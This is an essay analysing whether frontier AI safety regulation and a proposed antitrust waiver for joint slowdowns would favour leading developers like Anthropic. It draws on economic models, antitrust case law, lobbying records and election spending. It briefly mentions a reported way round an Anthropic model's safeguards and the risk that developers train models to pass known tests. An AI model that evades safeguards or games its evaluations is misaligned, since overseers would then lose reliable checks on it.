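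Erickson's suspicion about the silence is weaker. Three months before his column, the June framework said that complying with federal rules should give a company no immunity from liability. In November, in a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect" them. He wants regulation as well as liability. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly regards liability without a blanket exemption as the backstop for other duties. A company that wanted a law to give it cheap protection would be more likely to ask for compliance to count as a defence, which would be worth most to the company with the largest compliance department.

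A critic could object that Amodei has accepted only the liability that already exists. He wants courts to apportion responsibility by fault. A rule that made developers pay even when they had been careful would cost Anthropic more, but it would cost open developers more still, since they would have to pay for what strangers did with modified copies. Fault-based liability also favours the leader, because a court deciding what counts as reasonable care may look at what the best-known company does. A follower with different methods would then have to defend them.

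Liability is also a poor deterrent for a company that can't pay in full. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. A company that could pay in full has an expected cost of $10 million a year. A company with only $500 million can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $500,000 a year. Liability therefore burdens the rich leader more, as Erickson expects, but partly because it gives the poorer company too little reason to be careful.

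Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that liability alone would not make frontier developers careful enough, partly because companies are racing for market share and safety research has high upfront costs and benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. He suggests requiring insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from a specialised mutual insurer, which its policyholders would own. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it didn't fund the research.

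Compulsory insurance would make the company with $500 million pay for more of the risk it creates. That would be good for safety, but it would reduce the advantage that liability gives to followers. A mutual insurer could create a worse problem for newcomers. Trout envisages a single insurer covering a few major developers, so a new company might have to buy its cover from an organisation owned by its competitors. To prevent this, the law would have to let newcomers join on published terms, with premiums based on their own risks.

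### Entry and exit in recent economic models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines what happens when the government sets a minimum level of safety. Its model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use the provider's AI in their products, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Both the provider and the firms can spend money to make the AI safer. The provider's spending helps all the firms, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit because it has to bargain with each firm over the fee.

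Suppose ten firms would each save $2 million if the provider did $12 million of safety work. If the provider could recover half of those savings through higher fees, it would earn $10 million and lose $2 million overall, so it wouldn't do the work. Requiring the work would make the provider and its customers $8 million better off in total. Tsoy finds that moderate requirements for the provider can raise the industry's profit, but overly strict ones could make the provider leave the market. In his model, larger fines for accidents also increase safety spending but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both safety spending and profits but cost public money.

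These results challenge the idea that safety rules must burden the whole industry, but they can't show whether the leader gains. The main model has only one provider, so there are no rivals whose costs could rise. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, enforcement is perfect, and no firm can use AI to drive out its competitors. He leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for the frontier rules. The exit result is probably the most relevant here. If several providers faced the same strict minimum, the least profitable would presumably leave first, and that provider could easily be a follower.

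Tsoy mentions two related models from 2025. In the first, by Laufer and colleagues, there is one provider and one customer firm, and a weak safety rule can reduce spending on safety. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition. The second, by Jagadeesan and colleagues, assumes that a provider can enter the market only if its model is safe enough compared with others. Under a legal standard of that kind, unlike a fixed one, a leader could raise the barrier for newcomers by making its own model safer.

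*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines policies that make the sellers of AI products compete harder on quality, for example by stopping them from exaggerating what their products can do. When one provider supplies the AI model to two competing sellers, such policies always help consumers. They also raise the provider's profit and reduce the sellers'. The paper doesn't study safety rules, but its result suggests that requiring honest disclosure about AI products could benefit a company like Anthropic at the expense of start-ups that use its models, without raising any rival developer's costs.

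### Changing the design

The government could pay for the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. Small developers would no longer have to pay for tests. But budget cuts would bring back the queue for tests, and free tests would encourage companies to submit more models. A government tester might also favour the president's friends. In Anthropic's June essay, Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism, which followers would need at least as much as Anthropic.

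Fees in proportion to revenue would spare taxpayers the cost of testing. Suppose testing five developers' models costs $100 million a year. The table uses illustrative figures to compare a flat fee with one set at the same percentage of each developer's AI revenue.

| Developer's annual AI revenue | Flat fee | Fee scaled to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | $20 million (0.03%) | $49.8 million (0.08%) |
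| $40 billion | $20 million (0.05%) | $30.7 million (0.08%) |
| $20 billion | $20 million (0.1%) | $15.3 million (0.08%) |
| $5 billion | $20 million (0.4%) | $3.8 million (0.08%) |
| $500 million | $20 million (4%) | $0.4 million (0.08%) |

Fees scaled to revenue would remove most of the leader's advantage from the cost of testing, but not from the delay. They would also make the agency depend on the largest company for half of its budget, and the agency would lose income if it slowed the industry down. An open developer that gave its models away would pay almost nothing, even if those models were the hardest to test.

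Shared testing tools would save each developer from building its own. If a set of tests costs $30 million to develop, five companies could build it once instead of spending $150 million between them. But they could then all miss the same problems, and developers might train their models to pass the known tests. If the leader wrote the tools, they might also suit its own models best. An agency could reduce these risks by commissioning several sets of tests from different groups and keeping some of them secret.

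Small developers might not keep all of the subsidies they receive. Qian and colleagues found that when the government subsidises the computing that firms use to adapt a provider's model, the provider's profits can rise as well. A follower that trained its own models would keep more of the subsidy than a start-up that built on Claude.

Standards written by outsiders would make it harder for one company to have its own practice adopted as law. Outside groups already test frontier models, so Hot Air overstates the case when it argues that nobody outside a frontier company has the necessary expertise. But outsiders do depend on the companies for access and information. The standard-setters could ask every developer, including the smaller ones, to estimate what it would cost to comply with a draft, and then publish the estimates. Companies would probably exaggerate their costs, but an estimate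 much lower than the rest would show whose methods the draft resembled.

Expiry dates would force lawmakers to reconsider a rule. The annual review in Anthropic's framework is weaker, because the old criteria would stay in force if nobody acted. But companies that had paid to comply might lobby for renewal, just as the large textile mills wanted to keep the cotton-dust standard after they had bought their machines. Opponents of any regulation could also let a useful law die by doing nothing. And a developer that expected a security rule to lapse in three years would be reluctant to pay for defences meant to last ten. Congress could avoid some of these problems by making the duty permanent and letting only the detailed methods and thresholds expire, since they are the most likely to go out of date or to favour a particular company.

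## Would slowing down together amount to a cartel?

A rule can raise the profits of every company in an industry if it makes them all produce less and lets them charge more. Competitors who agree among themselves to do this form a cartel, and in the United States they can go to prison for it. Critics who call Amodei's plan a cartel mean that the leading companies would all gain by charging their customers more, which is a different accusation from raising rivals' costs.

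### How a rule can do a cartel's work

Salop and colleagues worked out when this happens among competing firms each too small to set the price. Suppose each firm makes 80 units in a modern factory at $4 apiece and 20 in an old factory at $9, and customers want every unit. The price is $9, because nobody would run the old factories for less. If a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit from the old factories, the price rises to $10. Each firm still breaks even on its 20 expensive units and earns $80 more on the other 80. Its customers pay $100 more, of which $20 covers the new cost.

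Usually customers also buy less when the price rises. Let ΔMC be the increase in the cost of the last unit sold, and let ε and ε_s be the elasticities of demand and of the whole industry's supply. The price rises by

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε/ε_s)

Each firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does. With ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, a rule that adds 60 cents to the cost of the last unit raises the price by 40 cents. If average costs rise by only 20 cents, each firm makes about 20 cents more per unit. If the rule adds 60 cents to the cost of every unit, each firm makes about 20 cents less per unit.

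The firms gain because the industry sells less. None of them could have arranged this alone, because a firm that cut its own output would have lost sales to the others. A dominant firm or a perfect cartel already controls how much it sells, so it can't profit from a rule that raises only its own costs. Companies that compete hard, as frontier developers do over new models, therefore have the most to gain from such a rule.

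Salop and colleagues then asked which rule an industry would get if firms had to outspend their opponents to win it. Suppose one group of firms can propose either of two rules. The first would earn the group $100 million and cost its rivals $80 million, and the second would earn it $90 million and cost them $50 million. If the group only has to show that it could outspend its rivals, it prefers the first rule. If it must actually spend as much as they stand to lose, the first rule leaves it $20 million and the second $40 million, so it prefers the second.

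Each remainder is also the amount by which the rule raises total industry profit. A group that can choose any possible rule will therefore propose the one that maximises that total, as a cartel would. The rivals get no compensation, because the money goes on lobbying.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that both groups foresee their gains and losses, that neither has trouble getting its members to contribute, and that officials passively accept the higher bid. The most important assumption is that consumers take no part in the bidding, because organising them would cost too much. If consumers stood to lose $60 million from the second rule and could spend that much to stop it, the group would have to spend $110 million to gain $90 million, so it would give up.

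This last assumption is doubtful for AI. Many customers are large businesses that can hire lobbyists, and investors in start-ups already oppose safety bills. Salop and colleagues also left out everyone outside the industry, including people a slowdown might save from an accident. The bidding result describes what a profit-seeking industry would ask for if nobody else took part, so it can't predict what Congress will pass.

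However, one of their arguments supports the critics' case. A dominant firm may want a rule that irreversibly raises its own costs, because rivals who expect it to keep its price high have less reason to fight the rule. So a company's willingness to be bound by a law doesn't prove that it expects the law to hurt it.

### Would the companies earn more if they all slowed down?

AI companies that slowed down together would save on training, as The American Conservative argues, and could sell each model for longer before replacing it. Whether these gains would outweigh the lost sales depends on where the revenue from new models comes from.

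Suppose two developers of equal size must each spend $10 billion on a new model to keep up. If new models only move customers from one developer to the other, each would save $10 billion if they both skipped a generation. If new models also bring in $30 billion of new revenue, split equally, each developer gets $15 billion for the $10 billion it spends, so skipping would cost each of them $5 billion. Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, skipping together is profitable only if the new models would bring in less than $20 billion of new revenue in total.

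The evidence on spending favours the critics, because companies that are losing money in a race have a reason to want it slowed. The American Conservative reports that OpenAI had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but its costs grew faster, and that xAI was still losing money. In his Townhall column, Erickson puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion, though he gives no source.

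But the revenue figures suggest that a slowdown would cost Anthropic, at least, more than it saved. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. The same growth in the next quarter would bring in $24.4 billion. If a slowdown cut growth to 20 per cent, the company would take in $20.2 billion, or $4.2 billion less. Its infrastructure commitments of $518 billion over ten years average about $13 billion a quarter, but it can cancel only about a fifth of that, which would save $2.6 billion. It could recover some of the loss by using the spare chips to serve customers or by renting them out.

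Shareholders have even more to lose from slower growth. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value when it went public at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect revenue to keep growing quickly.

These calculations make a long slowdown look like a bad way for Anthropic to make money, but they depend on my assumption about how much growth would fall, which nobody outside the company can check.

 

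Growth may depend less on new models than assumed above. Anthropic grew by 45 per cent in a quarter when users disliked several of its models, so much of the growth may have come from businesses that were only starting to use AI. There is also no public information on how much of each company's computing goes into training, or how far customers would tolerate higher prices. A developer with large losses and slow growth could gain from a slowdown that would hurt Anthropic.

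Any gain would also depend on which developers didn't take part. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down and Google didn't, Google would take their customers, and cheap Chinese models would hold prices down even if all the American companies took part. A voluntary pact among two or three developers would therefore earn them little. A law that bound every American frontier developer would come closer to creating a profitable cartel, but also to making people safer.

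### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", and ordinarily hear no justification for them.

The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a type of model when one such model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract between developers to stop is much riskier, because a court may see it as a plain restriction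 of output.

Each developer could instead sign a contract with the same auditor and promise to stop if the auditor reported a failure at any of them. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective, but one company's failure would still halt another's work. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but that all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

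Good intentions may not help either. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if an agreement were meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, which federal officials can't stop.

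Regulators have treated agreements about the pace of technology as cartels. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those agreements delayed a technology that protected the public, while Amodei wants to delay AI capabilities until protections catch up. The moral difference is large, but in each case competitors decide together how fast to improve a product.

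Asking the government for a rule is much safer. Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, competitors may lobby together even if they want to harm other firms. The conduct alleged in the 1965 case closely resembles raising rivals' costs. A miners' union and large coal companies had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that small mines could hardly afford, and the Court held that such lobbying did not break antitrust law. Anthropic and OpenAI could generally campaign together legally for a law purely to burden their competitors, as long as they were really trying to get it passed.

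The doctrine protects the request but not everything companies do to support it. In 1983, lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though it targeted the government. Developers who jointly stopped training until Congress passed a law would face the same legal problem.

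### Amodei's request and Sacks's reply

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that antitrust law made it helpful for the government to "mediate or at least enable" talks between the companies, as Erickson's Townhall column reports. He also said the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

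The waiver might not be so narrow. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as allowing competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Amodei suggested coordinating on the computing used for training, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies that agreed on these things would be jointly deciding what each made and when.

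Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied on X on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He added that they had business reasons to slow down, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers wanted reliable models.

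Sacks is right that a company doesn't need a waiver to slow down alone, and both companies have done so. He is less convincing about slowing down together, because in the same post he told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Section 1 covers exactly that kind of agreement between two companies with a duopoly. If he meant only that each should decide separately, each would still risk losing its customers to the other.

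In a November essay passage that thezvi discusses, Amodei responded to the suggestion that companies simply act responsibly on their own, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This is a good argument for a law but a poor one for a waiver, because a waiver would let those same companies set the terms of a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was also suspicious, though he gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". The combination is worse for competition than either part. Newcomers could win customers from companies that used an exemption alone to agree to hold back, and under regulation alone the established companies would still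 have to compete with one another. With both, the established companies could agree to hold back while regulation protected them from newcomers.

Others thought the waiver was unnecessary. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Several antitrust experts pointed out that authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules behind a waiver. Some lawmakers had the same worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. If Lehane and the experts are right, companies can already have most safety conversations, and a waiver would mainly add permission to agree on the pace of development.

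### What government involvement would change

A government official's presence at the negotiations does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 oil companies that had jointly propped up the price of gasoline told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known and approved. The Court said such approval would not have given them immunity. The Justice Department and the FTC can say they don't intend to sue, but states and private plaintiffs still could. Without a supporting statute, government mediation would therefore reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it.

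The Defense Production Act already provides something close to an antitrust waiver. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A similar waiver for AI companies would at least require someone outside them to consider whether it was needed.

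Other protections would do little to protect a slowdown. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and damages are limited if the companies notify the government. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to restore an old presumption that collaborations are legal if the participants have no more than 20 per cent of the market. Together, the leading developers would probably exceed that share, since Claude Code alone accounted for 54 per cent of business spending on AI coding. The presumption also never applied to agreements that are illegal per se.

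A statute that ordered a slowdown would remove most of the legal problem, but not the economic one. If every developer has to wait 90 days, customers wait as long as they would under a private agreement. But with a statute, legislators can weigh the delay against the danger, which judges refused to do for the engineers. Customers and smaller companies can also argue about the terms before it takes effect.

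### Which agreements threaten competition most?

| What the companies agree on | Example | Likely legal treatment without a statute | Main danger to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practice | Shared tests and reports of accidents | Usually the rule of reason | Standards that exclude a rival |
| Timing | Everyone waits 90 days before using a new model for research | Serious risk of per se illegality | Slower improvement |
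| Output or price | A joint cap on training, or a minimum price | Usually illegal per se | Fewer or worse products, higher prices |

Agreements on safety practice carry the least antitrust risk, because companies that share a test for dangerous abilities can still compete to build the best model that passes it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants courts to apply the rule of reason to safety testing and standards, with explicit protection where appropriate. Clearer rules may help. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites this limit as a possible effect of antitrust uncertainty. The companies also had trade secrets to protect, so the law may not have been the main obstacle.

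Companies can use even a safety standard to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a competing plastic product, and the Supreme Court held that the Noerr–Pennington doctrine did not protect them. Companies that write a joint standard for AI could use it to exclude open-weight models in the same way.

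Agreements on output or price carry the most legal risk. Felstead gives the example of two leading developers that agree not to undercut each other, so that both can afford safety research. The money might well go to safety, but courts would condemn the agreement without considering how the money would be spent. A developer that wants more money for safety research can ask Congress for a tax or a subsidy instead.

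Agreements on timing are harder to classify. Frontier developers compete largely by releasing better models, so a delay of a few weeks matters more than in most industries, and an agreement on when to build models is close to an agreement on output. The risk of collusion is smaller if the delay starts with a failed test and ends when the developer fixes the fault, because the companies can't prolong it just to keep selling old models. A fixed delay is easier to abuse if the companies choose its length.

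Monitoring raises a similar concern. The American Conservative compares Amodei's evaluators to the published rates that railway cartels wanted, which let each member see whether another was secretly offering discounts. The comparison fits if the evaluators tell competitors how fast each company is moving. It fits much less well if they report only to a regulator, which could set and publish the waiting period itself so that companies would never have to discuss release dates with one another.

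## Does the AI companies' lobbying fit the theory?

If AI companies want safety rules mainly to make money, we should see signs of it in their lobbying. A company acting as a bootlegger would support rules that cost it little and its rivals a lot, and would try to weaken rules that were expensive for itself. It would oppose exemptions for small competitors, because what they supply keeps prices down. It would also leave most of the public argument to campaigners, although the growers in Yandle's ethanol example made the moral case themselves.

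A company that sincerely feared AI would sometimes support rules that hurt it, and would accept amendments that made those rules stricter. But much of its lobbying would look like a bootlegger's, because both would want the law to bind competitors, support rules that require what they already do, and object to clumsy drafting.

### Positions on particular bills

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. In June, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials to soften the draft. The company had told them in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

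OpenAI began lobbying against the "high-risk" label in Europe before it asked for an American licence, although critics often describe a company that asked for rules and then fought them. The European lobbying also fits the bootlegger theory badly. The label would have imposed heavy fixed costs on developers of general-purpose models, and newcomers would have found these hardest to bear, so a company looking for a barrier to entry would have had reason to support it. OpenAI's request for an American licence could still have been self-interested, since the company might have hoped to help design it.

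California's SB 1047 divided the companies in 2024. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and OpenAI argued in an August letter that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Musk, whose company xAI trailed the leading companies, supported it. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited enforcement before harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

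Anthropic's amendments fit the prediction that a bootlegger weakens costly rules, but they would have helped its rivals too. They are also hard to reconcile with its later position. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove an agency and limit action before harm occurs, but in 2026 Amodei asked Congress for an agency that could block models in advance. Critics can point out that Anthropic had moved to the front of the industry by then, and Anthropic can reply that the models had become much more dangerous. Because both changes happened over the same two years, we can't tell from the reversal which one mattered.

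Anthropic endorsed California's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025, before the governor signed it. The company argued that a law would stop competitors from cutting back on disclosure. It already published most of what the bill required, so complying would cost it little, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI and Google published similar documents, so the law added little to the costs of Anthropic's main rivals.

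OpenAI's position on SB 53 looks more like one of Yandle's suspicious details. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the European code, while Meta had refused. The change would have spared OpenAI paperwork but done nothing for a newcomer with neither kind of agreement. It would also have prevented pointless duplication, which is a good enough reason to ask for it.

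In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that New York's RAISE Act could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor breaches and so endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. A company acting as a bootlegger would normally keep quiet about a burden on small rivals. Clark's concern may have been a popular way to criticise a bill that Anthropic disliked for other reasons, but either way the company wasn't trying to make the bill harsher. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law after the governor negotiated a milder version.

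The companies also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that spring, Amodei argued against it in The New York Times, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposing the ban meant accepting that Anthropic could face laws from all fifty states. But start-ups would face the same laws with fewer lawyers, so a critic could argue that his position also fits the theory.

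The most suspicious detail in Anthropic's recent lobbying is the low threshold in sample legislation that, according to Hot Air, the company circulated in Congress. Hot Air says the legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The site estimates that today's frontier models use about 10^27. If the sample bill keeps the size conditions of Anthropic's June framework, small companies would remain exempt, and the lower threshold would add well-funded companies that train somewhat smaller models. Some of these could become serious rivals. Anthropic also had a safety reason for a lower threshold, having warned when it endorsed SB 53 that even 10^26 might miss some powerful models.

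In mid-2026 Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way round the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the federal government responded by imposing export controls on the company. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quotes an unnamed source who thought an agreed scale for judging such weaknesses might have prevented this. That experience gives Anthropic reason to want a statute with fixed criteria, whether or not it hopes to burden other companies, and reason to doubt that officials would use their discretion in its favour.

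OpenAI moved towards regulation later. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. This is consistent with its earlier position on who should regulate, since it had opposed California's bill two years before partly because it wanted national rules instead. Its support for binding limits on capability is newer, and its response to a bill that contains such a limit will show how firm that support is.

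### Who pays for the campaigns

The opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Meta publishes open-weight models, which some safety rules would effectively prohibit. Nvidia sells chips that export controls keep out of China and that a cap on computing would make less useful. In 2025, Anthropic argued for tighter export controls and said that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps. Nvidia dismissed such stories as "tall tales". Venture capital firms own shares in companies that may one day cross the threshold at which the rules apply to them.

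These companies have also spent far more on lobbying. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, according to federal disclosures. Meta's figure covers everything it lobbies about, including privacy and children's safety, so it overstates the difference on AI. It still shows that a company can have influence in Washington without new regulation.

The biggest political fund in the dispute, Leading the Future, opposes strict rules. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with over $100 million in backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions, including one gift of $20 million, to an associated nonprofit,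 Public First Action.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used Federal Election Commission records to trace the two networks' spending. The networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) to support or oppose Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. He lost in June. Because Bores wrote the RAISE Act, he was a nearly ideal target for a fund that wants to discourage other legislators from writing safety bills.

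Spending fell after the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, while its network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the competitive candidates Leading the Future backed then lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

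Yandle's bootlegger lobbies quietly, and in this case the side that opposes regulation fits that description better. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Anthropic has publicly announced its support for Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections, but the gifts can still free up the group's other money for that purpose.

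OpenAI's position is harder to describe, because the company said it favoured safety rules while its president, Brockman, was paying for a campaign against a safety law's author. He used his own money, not OpenAI's. In September, the month OpenAI called for national rules, he backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework for AI, so support for "national rules" can mean anything from strict limits to a light federal law that overrides the states.

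Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. The total gives a fair idea of how much rich donors can spend on a policy dispute, but it is a poor measure of the industry's power to get any particular law, because it includes money that donors gave to defeat each other's candidates.

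The size of Anthropic's gift doesn't reveal the company's motive either. Suppose a law would raise the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1 per cent, or $15 billion. A $20 million gift would pay for itself if it raised the law's chance of passing by only about 0.13 percentage points. We might therefore expect a profit-seeking company to spend much more, as in Salop and colleagues' model of competing bids. But economists have long noticed that political spending is small compared with the gains it supposedly buys, so modest spending isn't good evidence of sincerity.

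### What studies of capture have found

People who study AI policy have mostly worried that companies will weaken regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or badly balanced ones. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

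Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't yet seeking moats because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date, since Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter. The second is still a good reason to doubt that paperwork shuts out frontier developers, but it doesn't apply to a rule that delays a rival or stops it from publishing its weights.

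Another expert, a former congressional staffer, came closer to the critics' view and said that a large company might want its existing practices written into law to avoid new compliance spending while competitors had to reach the same level. This describes SB 53 quite well, except that Anthropic's main competitors were already near that level.

Wei and colleagues also write, based on two press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. That evidence is too thin to measure the pattern, but it is a useful warning. A quiet bootlegger does the opposite, wanting the rule more than he admits. Most of their experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13, but these counts don't measure how much either one changes policy.

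In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and searched 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, each appearing in about 15 per cent of the articles. Again, these are the arguments of companies that want less regulation.

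The numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they then settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing copyright or privacy law, so it covers much more than Stigler or Yandle meant by capture. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how far capture occurs.

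Neither study tests whether a particular company would profit from a particular rule, so neither can refute the charge against Anthropic. But they show that critics who speak only of companies seeking too much regulation leave out the kind of influence researchers report most. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

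Dickinson, like the R Street Institute, thinks officials' lack of expertise makes capture more likely. Axios reports that the federal testing centre, CAISI, had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026, while one think tank thought it needed $84 million a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $15 million every two hours.

### Are the Baptists independent?

Amodei said that outside evaluators should work inside every frontier developer, and named the non-profit METR as an example. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", Townhall reports. If he is right, the Baptist and the bootlegger may be less separate than they look, and a law requiring this could let people with ties to Anthropic inspect its rivals.

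The accusation of direct payment is the easiest to check. METR says it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It does accept large amounts of free model use from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic therefore can't punish METR by cutting a fee, though it could withdraw access to its models.

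METR has well-documented personal ties to AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some of its staff used to work at Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. That standard is reasonable, but most people who understand frontier models have worked with or befriended someone at the companies that build them.

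Some of METR's money comes from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its donor list includes Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric Schmidt and his wife, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Both men took part in Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Tallinn led that round, according to Anthropic's announcement, though Townhall says Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, did.

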